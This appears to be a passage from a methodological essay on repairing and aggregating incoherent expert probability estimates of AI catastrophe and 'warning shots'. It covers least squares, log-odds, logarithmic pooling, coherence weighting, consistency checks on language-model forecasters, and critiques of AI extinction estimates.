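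### Estimates near zero

Least squares works badly for very small probabilities because it treats a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% as the same size as a rise from 25% to 25.4%. Suppose a skeptic puts P(C) at 0.1%, P(W) at 10%, P(C|W) at 5% and P(C|¬W) at 0.05%. The implied P(C) is 0.545%, more than five times the stated figure. The repair barely changes the 5% but lowers P(C|¬W) to an impossible −0.17%. If the researcher rules out negative values, P(C|¬W) becomes exactly zero, and the skeptic appears certain that there will be no catastrophe without a warning shot.

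*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) illustrates the problem with an imaginary epidemiologist who gives a 50% chance that the next flu pandemic will come in a certain year and a 10% chance that it won't. Least squares adds 20 percentage points to each, giving 70% and 30%. A measure based on relative entropy multiplies both by the same factor, giving 83% and 17%. Multiplying a small probability can't make it negative, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% counts as a fivefold change.

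For a set of answers like the skeptic's, Hess and Levine use a form of relative entropy in which the cost of replacing a stated probability *q* with a repaired probability *p* is:

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]

This distance matches the logarithmic scoring rule, which severely penalizes anyone who gives a tiny probability to something that happens. By this measure, a move from 0.1% to 0.5% is about 95 times as large as a move from 25% to 25.4%.

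Lindley and colleagues suggest applying least squares to the log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], instead of to the probabilities. They argue that people judge probabilities near 0% or 100% more precisely, in absolute terms, than those near 50%. A skeptic who says 0.1% might mean 0.05% or 0.2%, but surely doesn't mean 3%. In log-odds, going from 0.1% to 0.2% is about as large a change as going from one in three to one in two.

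With P(W) fixed at 10%, the three methods give the skeptic these answers:

| Method | P(C) | With a warning shot | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Least squares, with no negative values | 0.50% | 4.96% | 0% |
| Relative entropy | 0.45% | 4.3% | 0.01% |
| Log-odds | 0.27% | 2.3% | 0.04% |

Relative entropy avoids the zero but still mostly repairs the answers by raising P(C). Log-odds spread the correction more evenly, multiplying P(C) by 2.7 and dividing P(C|W) by 2.2. That seems the fairest way to treat an expert who is equally unsure of all three answers in proportion to their size. For the expert at 12%, the choice hardly matters, since relative entropy and log-odds both give 16.4% instead of 16.6%.

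### When to leave the conflict standing

All of these methods produce an answer, however badly the original answers conflict. Brown saw how this can mislead while helping a US government agency estimate the demand for energy. Each figure could be calculated in up to a dozen ways, and the results sometimes differed by a factor of three or more. The usual formula for pooling estimates gave a narrow range around the average even when the separate ranges didn't overlap. Least squares has the same defect, because the precision it gives doesn't depend on how much the original answers conflict.

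A researcher can check whether random error could plausibly explain the gap. If the errors in the expert's three estimates are independent and of equal size, the typical gap should be about 1.2 times the typical error in one answer. For an expert whose answers are usually within three points of what they mean, the typical gap would be 3.7 points, so a gap of seven is unusual but possible. If the expert insists that every answer is accurate to within a point, the typical gap would be only 1.2 points. Seven points is almost six times that, so the answers probably don't all reflect a single opinion.

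Pettigrew treats the incoherent probabilities as what the person really thinks, without assuming that a coherent opinion lies behind them. The expert may have based the 12% on the record of earlier technologies and the conditional estimates on arguments about how AI systems behave, without ever deciding how far the record applies to AI. In that case, the 16.6% is an average of two views, and the expert may neither believe it nor hold the reasons that would support it. The average also hides the most useful thing the expert could have said, that the estimate depends on whether AI resembles earlier technologies.

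In that case, the researcher can ask for all the estimates twice, once from each point of view. The expert might give a P(W) of 40% both times. Their estimates of P(C) might be 12% overall, 16% with a warning shot and 9% without one when they reason from the record, and 19%, 25% and 15% when they reason from the arguments about AI. Each set is coherent, allowing for rounding. If the expert can then say how much they trust each point of view, the researcher can weight the two sets accordingly and treat the average as the expert's considered opinion. With equal trust, the overall P(C) would be 15.5%.

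The nuclear official's conflict was easier to resolve, because population growth and personal anguish both mattered and he could take both into account every time. Someone who is unsure whether the past is a guide to AI can't resolve that doubt just by remembering to consider the past.

Pointing out a contradiction can also lead experts to change an answer without rethinking it. A survey like that of McCaslin and colleagues, which prompted people to revise answers that failed its check, accepts any change that passes. The quickest way to pass is to copy the implied value into the box, and a copied 19% looks the same in the data as one reached after an hour of reflection.

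The researcher can offer "leave my answers as they are" as a choice and ask for a reason before accepting a change. With enough experts, the researcher could show half of them the implied P(C) first and the other half the implied conditional estimates. If most experts changed whichever answer was questioned first, they were probably complying with the prompt. The researcher could also repeat the questions a month later, without showing the earlier answers, to see whether the revision lasted or the expert went back to 12%.

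Lindley and colleagues accepted that the simpler policy of letting people resolve their own inconsistencies however they like would often be good enough. They defended the formal method because it makes people state how sure they are of each answer. This suggests that if the expert can choose a revision and explain it, their choice should stand, even if least squares would give a different figure. If the expert thinks the answers are just rough and has no preference, the researcher can calculate a figure using least squares or log-odds, and should label it as calculated.

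If the expert understands the conflict, stands by both sides of it and can't say how much to trust each, the researcher should leave it unresolved. This matters most when 12% and 19% would lead to different decisions. Brown and Lindley say that the energy agency had often published the estimate it thought best and suppressed the others, because conflicting figures were politically embarrassing. An honest entry for this expert would give 12% as the direct estimate and 19% as the figure implied by the other three answers, with the expert's reasons for each. The researcher should keep the original answers even when a repair succeeds, since anyone who later wants to give more weight to coherent experts will need to know how large the gap was.

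## Combining experts, and whether coherence predicts accuracy

A panel's average answers can contradict one another even if every member is coherent. McCaslin and colleagues asked eight superforecasters (generalists with outstanding forecasting records) about the warning shot in which AI systems shut people out of banking, voting and other parts of ordinary life. Their average P(W) was 16%, and their average relative risk, P(C|W) divided by P(C), was 13.4.

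For one coherent person, P(W) times the relative risk equals P(W|C), the share of catastrophes that follow a warning shot, so it can't exceed 1. But the panel's average P(W) times its average relative risk of 13.4 is 2.1. The 13.4 comes mainly from one forecaster, who thought the warning shot very unlikely but would raise their estimate of catastrophe a hundredfold if it happened. For a different warning shot, a disaster in which AI kills more than a million people and the world responds weakly, the averages were 6% and 23.2, whose product is 1.4.

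### How averages come apart

Two coherent experts are enough to reproduce the effect. Expert A thinks a warning shot is very unlikely but would greatly raise their estimate of catastrophe. Expert B thinks one is fairly likely and would not change their estimate.

| | Warning shot | Catastrophe if there is one | Catastrophe overall | Relative risk | Relative risk × P(W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
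| Expert A | 0.5% | 10% | 0.1% | 100 | 0.5 |
| Expert B | 30% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1 | 0.3 |
| Each answer averaged separately | 15.25% | 5.1% | 0.15% | 50.5 | 7.7 |
| Joint probabilities averaged first | 15.25% | 0.36% | 0.15% | 2.4 | 0.37 |

In the third row, A's hundredfold increase applies to an event with a 15% chance, although A gives that event only a 0.5% chance. A researcher can avoid this by averaging P(C and W), which is 0.05% for A and 0.06% for B. Dividing the average, 0.055%, by the average P(W) gives a P(C|W) of 0.36%.

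That figure is much closer to B's 0.2% than to A's 10% because averaging the joint probabilities gives B 60 times A's weight, given a warning shot. This weighting makes sense because B thought a warning shot 60 times as likely as A did, so if one occurs, it is evidence that B understands the situation better.

If the same experts answered all three questions, a researcher can therefore safely publish the averages of P(C), P(W) and P(C and W) and derive the conditional estimates from them. The researcher can also publish the average P(C|W) or average relative risk to describe what panel members think, but readers shouldn't combine either one with the average P(W) unless all the experts gave the same P(W).

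Medians can be incoherent even for joint probabilities. Suppose three experts put the chances of a catastrophe with a warning shot and a catastrophe without one at 1% and 9%, 9% and 1%, and 1% and 1%. The medians are 1% and 1%, which sum to 2%, but the median P(C) is 10%.

In the survey with sixteen scenarios, McCaslin and colleagues averaged the seven forecasters' probabilities for each scenario separately from their probabilities of extinction given that scenario. The averages implied a P(C) of 0.94%. Judging by the individual changes reported, the forecasters' individual estimates of P(C) can't have averaged more than about 0.8%. Averaging the two sets of probabilities separately could explain the difference.

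Averaging can also hide contradictions within each expert's estimates. The expert who gives 40% for P(W), and 25% and 15% for catastrophe with and without a warning shot, says 12% overall, though these estimates imply 19%. If a colleague gives 40%, 15% and 10%, which imply 12%, but says 19% overall, their averages are 40%, 20%, 12.5% and 15.5%, which are coherent. Researchers need to check each expert's estimates before averaging them, and should publish the spread of the gaps between stated and implied overall estimates as well as the average gap.

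### When a warning shot moves the panel

If a warning shot occurs and both experts adopt their conditional estimates, the panel's average rises from 0.15% to 5.1%. If none occurs, it falls to about 0.13%. Weighting these two results by the panel's average P(W) gives an expected later average of 0.88%, almost six times the current one. The panel's average therefore violates conservation of expected evidence, although neither expert's estimates do. This happens because the panel still gives A and B equal weight after an event that B had considered more likely than A had.

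Logarithmic pooling avoids this. For two experts, the researcher multiplies their probabilities for each of the four possible outcomes (catastrophe or not, with or without a warning shot), takes the square root of each product and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For A and B, this gives a P(W) of 4.3%, a P(C) of 0.16% and a P(C|W) of 1.5%. The researcher would get the same 1.5% by waiting for the warning shot and then pooling the experts' new estimates. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests this kind of pooling for experts who interpret the same evidence differently.

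The choice of method matters a lot when experts are far apart. For a skeptic at 0.1% and a concerned expert at 20%, the ordinary average is about 10%, and logarithmic pooling gives 1.6%. Hess and Levine show that when several people judge one event, both results can come from the same kind of repair, which finds the single probability nearest to all their answers. If relative entropy is used to measure nearness, one order of its two arguments gives the logarithmic result and the reverse order gives the ordinary average.

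Logarithmic pooling also lets a single expert who answers exactly 0% bring the pooled probability to zero. McCaslin and colleagues chose ordinary averages for their survey. A single extreme answer could dominate those averages, but they accepted this because an outlier in a small sample may represent a real faction in a larger population.

### Repairing a whole panel

Experts often answer different questions, and then even ordinary averages of coherent answers can conflict. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, give an example with three judges and two events, *p* and *q*:

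| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 75% | 20% | no answer |
| Bob | 60% | no answer | 40% |
| Chris | no answer | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 67.5% | 10% | 20% |

Each judge is coherent, but the averages make "*p* and *q*" more likely than *q* alone.

For such cases, Osherson and Vardi (2006) proposed the coherent approximation principle, which applies least-squares repair to all the judges' answers at once. Here it would move *q* and "*p* and *q*" to 15% each and leave *p* at 67.5%. A researcher can get the same result by averaging the answers to each question and then repairing the averages, giving more weight to questions that more people answered. Pettigrew distinguishes this from repairing each person's answers first and then averaging them.

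The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of events grows. Predd and colleagues instead made small groups of related answers consistent, one group at a time, and repeated the process until the numbers stopped changing. This took about ten seconds on a data set with 1,598 different events, while an earlier method had taken hours. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) develops the approach for panels whose members skip questions.

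Predd and colleagues tested joint adjustment on five sets of forecasts, about share prices, economic indicators, two basketball games, and house prices and pollution in Houston. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Joint adjustment lowered scores by 3% to 14% compared with ordinary averaging. For the share-price forecasts, the judges' original answers scored 0.309, ordinary averages 0.286 and jointly adjusted answers 0.245.

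Part of this improvement was guaranteed, because a least-squares repair lowers the total squared error whichever events happen. A better test is how much higher the judges' probabilities were for events that happened than for events that didn't, since the repair isn't guaranteed to widen that gap. Repairing each judge's answers separately widened it in all five sets. Adjusting the whole panel's answers jointly improved on that only for share prices.

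### Giving coherent experts more weight

Repair treats every judge's answers alike. Coherence weighting also uses the size of each person's contradiction:

1. Repair the person's answers.
2. Measure the distance between the original and repaired answers (the square root of the sum of squared changes).
3. Give the person a weight that falls as the distance grows, for example e^(−*b* × distance), where a larger *b* penalizes incoherence more.
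4. Take the weighted average of everyone's repaired answers.

Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, applied weights of this kind to nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people about the 2008 US presidential election. The weights made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than joint adjustment alone did. Karvetski and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, report that repair and weighting together improved on a simple average by up to 30%.

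These methods could badly distort a survey about AI catastrophe, because they measure distance in percentage points. With *b* at 100, the expert who says 12% where the parts add up to 19% gets a weight of about 0.018, compared with 1 for a perfectly coherent person. A skeptic who says 0.1% where the parts add up to 0.545% gets a weight of about 0.75. The skeptic counts more than 40 times as much as the other expert, even though the skeptic's two figures differ by a factor of more than five and the other expert's by a factor of 1.6. The weighted average would fall mainly because people with low estimates can't be off by many percentage points. Measuring distance in log-odds would reduce the problem.

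### Why coherence might go with knowledge

Early studies found no consistent link between people's coherence and their accuracy. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) argue that those studies were too small and that their measure of coherence let errors in opposite directions cancel out. Later research did find a link. For example, it found evidence that superforecasters are more coherent than other forecasters.

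Collins and colleagues reanalyzed two sets of experiments. In one, 58 students judged general knowledge statements, such as whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin, or either of the two. Coherence weighting cut the average error by up to 21.4% compared with equal weights. In the other, 2,858 people received statistics about two species of turtle and their genes, and had to work out the missing probabilities. Coherence weighting cut the error there by up to 38.0%. The turtle questions involved conditional probabilities, and Collins and colleagues knew of nobody who had applied this type of repair to such probabilities before.

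They suggest a separate explanation for each result. In the turtle problem, people had all the numbers they needed, so they got the right answer by reasoning coherently. In the general knowledge test, coherence was a sign of expertise. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will answer 100% for Armstrong, 0% for Aldrin and 100% for one or the other. These answers are coherent even if the person has never heard of the rule connecting them.

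Neither explanation applies easily to AI catastrophe. Nobody can give an expert the true P(W) and P(C|W) to combine, and nobody knows the outcome as people know who walked on the moon. An expert who knows a lot about AI systems may still be bad at turning that knowledge into percentages, while one who knows little may produce coherent estimates by using a calculator.

The experiments also showed that coherence is a better sign of knowledge when it is hard to achieve by calculation. In the general knowledge test, weighting worked better when researchers separated related questions with dozens of others, because people who were guessing forgot their earlier guesses while people who knew the answer stayed coherent. Printing all four questions about warning shots on one page of a survey helps experts answer consistently, but makes their consistency less informative. A researcher who wants to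 use coherence as a weight should spread the questions out, record the original answers, and then show the expert any contradictions.

Some people are coherent for bad reasons. In the turtle experiments, four participants answered 50% to everything, which was coherent but wrong by about 25 percentage points on average. When the weights penalized incoherence most harshly, larger groups sometimes did worse because they were more likely to include one of these people. Some people also use 50% to mean that they don't know, a similar pattern that Karvetski and colleagues call the "fifty–fifty blip". An expert who answers 50% for catastrophe overall, with a warning shot, and without one satisfies the law of total probability exactly, as does an expert who answers 0% to all three.

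Coherence on some questions was also a weak guide to accuracy on others. When the students answered related general knowledge questions together, weighting them by their coherence on other topics barely improved accuracy. This weighting worked better in the turtle problem, where the same skill helped with every question. A researcher therefore shouldn't choose which AI experts to trust by testing their coherence on, say, election forecasts.

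### Language models as forecasters

Language models can answer thousands of related questions, so researchers can use them to test the connection between coherence and accuracy on a much larger scale. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built forecasters from eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. They used questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and questions they generated from news articles. All the questions closed in the spring and summer of 2024, so the researchers could score the forecasts.

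They turned the questions into related sets and applied ten checks. Two of these are closely connected to warning shots:

- the conditional check, P(W)P(C|W) = P(C and W);
- the expected-evidence check, which is the law of total probability for P(C), P(W) and the two conditional estimates.

They measured each violation in two ways. The betting measure is the largest profit that someone could guarantee by trading against the model's answers as if they were market prices. The statistical measure is how surprising such a large discrepancy would be from a coherent forecaster who estimates probabilities by sampling possible futures.

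The table gives the correlation between each forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score. A correlation near 1 means the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Platform questions, betting | Platform questions, statistical | News questions, betting | News questions, statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
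| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. The expected-evidence check, which tests the law of total probability, did so in only one of the four comparisons, possibly because it is easier to pass without knowing anything. As Paleka and colleagues note, a forecaster that always says 50% passes it. The same forecaster fails the conditional check, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

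This suggests adding a fifth question to a survey of experts, about the chance that a warning shot and a catastrophe both happen. People who answer 50% to everything would then fail the coherence check, although people who answer 0% to everything would still pass. Some experts would also misread "and" as "if", so the researcher would have to check for that before drawing conclusions.

Even the high correlations don't show that consistency makes a model accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Errors on a general test of college-level knowledge also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions. The conditional check correlated more strongly, so it may measure something more than general ability.

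The models often contradicted themselves. On the betting measure, o1-mini failed the expected-evidence check in 47% of the cases from forecasting platforms and 45% of those from news articles. A model failed if its violation was at least as large as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. All of these models date from 2024 and have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so the failure rates are weak evidence about today's systems.

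Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a model more accurate by making it consistent. Their ArbitrageForecaster generates questions related to the original one, gets the model's probability for each, adjusts the probabilities until they are consistent and returns the adjusted answer to the original question. With GPT-4o mini, this improved consistency on the check used for the adjustment, but the improvement was smallest when that check was expected evidence. It didn't reliably improve consistency on other checks or the accuracy of the forecasts.

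This doesn't conflict with the theorem that repair lowers the total penalty, because a single forecast in the set can still get worse. The failure matters for anyone training AI forecasters, because once a model learns to pass consistency checks, greater consistency may no longer mean greater accuracy. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that close in 2028, which will show whether the correlation holds over a longer period.

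All ten checks compare answers given at one time, so a model could pass them all and still fail the test in *Martingale Score* if its estimates move predictably as it reasons.

### If the probabilities are too unreliable to use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject such estimates whether or not they are coherent. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in three ways. One is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. Another is to calculate from a trusted model, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but no such model of AI exists. The last is to point to a record of good judgment, but success in predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

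A track record is also almost no help in judging forecasts of very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports less than 1%. To show that this forecaster is worse than one who reports every probability exactly, a researcher would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic scoring rule, or a trillion with the Brier score. Combining forecasters doesn't solve the problem if they share a bias, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to take up AI forecasting.

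They don't object to such forecasts as academic work, and they think forecasts of nearer and more measurable events can help governments. But they think governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on extinction estimates, and argue that such restrictions would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that anyone who distrusts all the estimates also has little basis for being confident that restrictions would increase the risk.

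If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, passing a coherence check could do harm by making a guess look like a measurement. Failing one still shows, before the outcome is known, that at least one number is wrong. A coherence check can even expose the forecaster who never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are all far below that, this forecaster will say 1% for catastrophe overall, 1% with a warning shot and 1% without one, and will pass. But if a researcher lists ten separate routes to catastrophe that can't occur together, the forecaster will give each of them 1%, which adds up to 10%, against 1% for catastrophe overall. Detecting the floor this way takes ten questions, while detecting it by scoring forecasts might take a hundred million of them, although unpacking catastrophe into separate routes can produce the same pattern in people who have no such floor.

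Some checks don't need a probability of catastrophe. A minister might refuse to put a number on extinction but say that a warning shot is 40% likely and would make extinction seem five times as probable as it does now. That is impossible whatever the starting figure, because an event with a 40% chance can raise the probability of extinction by a factor of at most 2.5. Narayanan and Kapoor might also accept the 40% as a forecast, if the warning shot has a clear definition and an early deadline.

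Lohn would still ask for probabilities, but would also ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. In his example, someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the *Belief* in a star is one in six. As many as four sides could have stars, so its *Plausibility* is four in six. If asked for a probability, the person might reasonably say one in three, based on the sides they have seen. The gap between Belief and Plausibility shows how much they don't know.

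Two people with very different probabilities of catastrophe could therefore agree about the evidence for it. In Lohn's example, a skeptic at 0.1% and a concerned expert at 25% both have a Belief of 0.05%. But the skeptic has strong evidence against catastrophe, while the concerned expert has almost no evidence either way. Readers can't see this from a single probability or from an average of the two.

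Combining such answers is no easier than combining probabilities. If two independent experts have Beliefs of 15% and 20% and treat the rest as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they instead count the rest as evidence against catastrophe, their combined Belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule used to combine them. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results and that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable.

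The coherence check also changes if an expert's numbers are Beliefs or Plausibilities rather than probabilities. Belief in a catastrophe can exceed the sum of the Beliefs in a catastrophe with and without a warning shot, because an expert may have evidence that a catastrophe is coming but none about whether a warning shot will precede it. It can't be less than the sum. The Plausibility of a catastrophe can be less than the corresponding sum but not more. Suppose an expert gives 12% for catastrophe, 10% for catastrophe after a warning shot and 9% for catastrophe without one. Because 12% is less than the 19% sum, these answers are contradictory as probabilities or Beliefs, but they may be consistent as Plausibilities. Before telling the expert that 12% should be 19%, a researcher should ask whether the expert meant how likely a catastrophe is or how far the evidence fails to rule one out.
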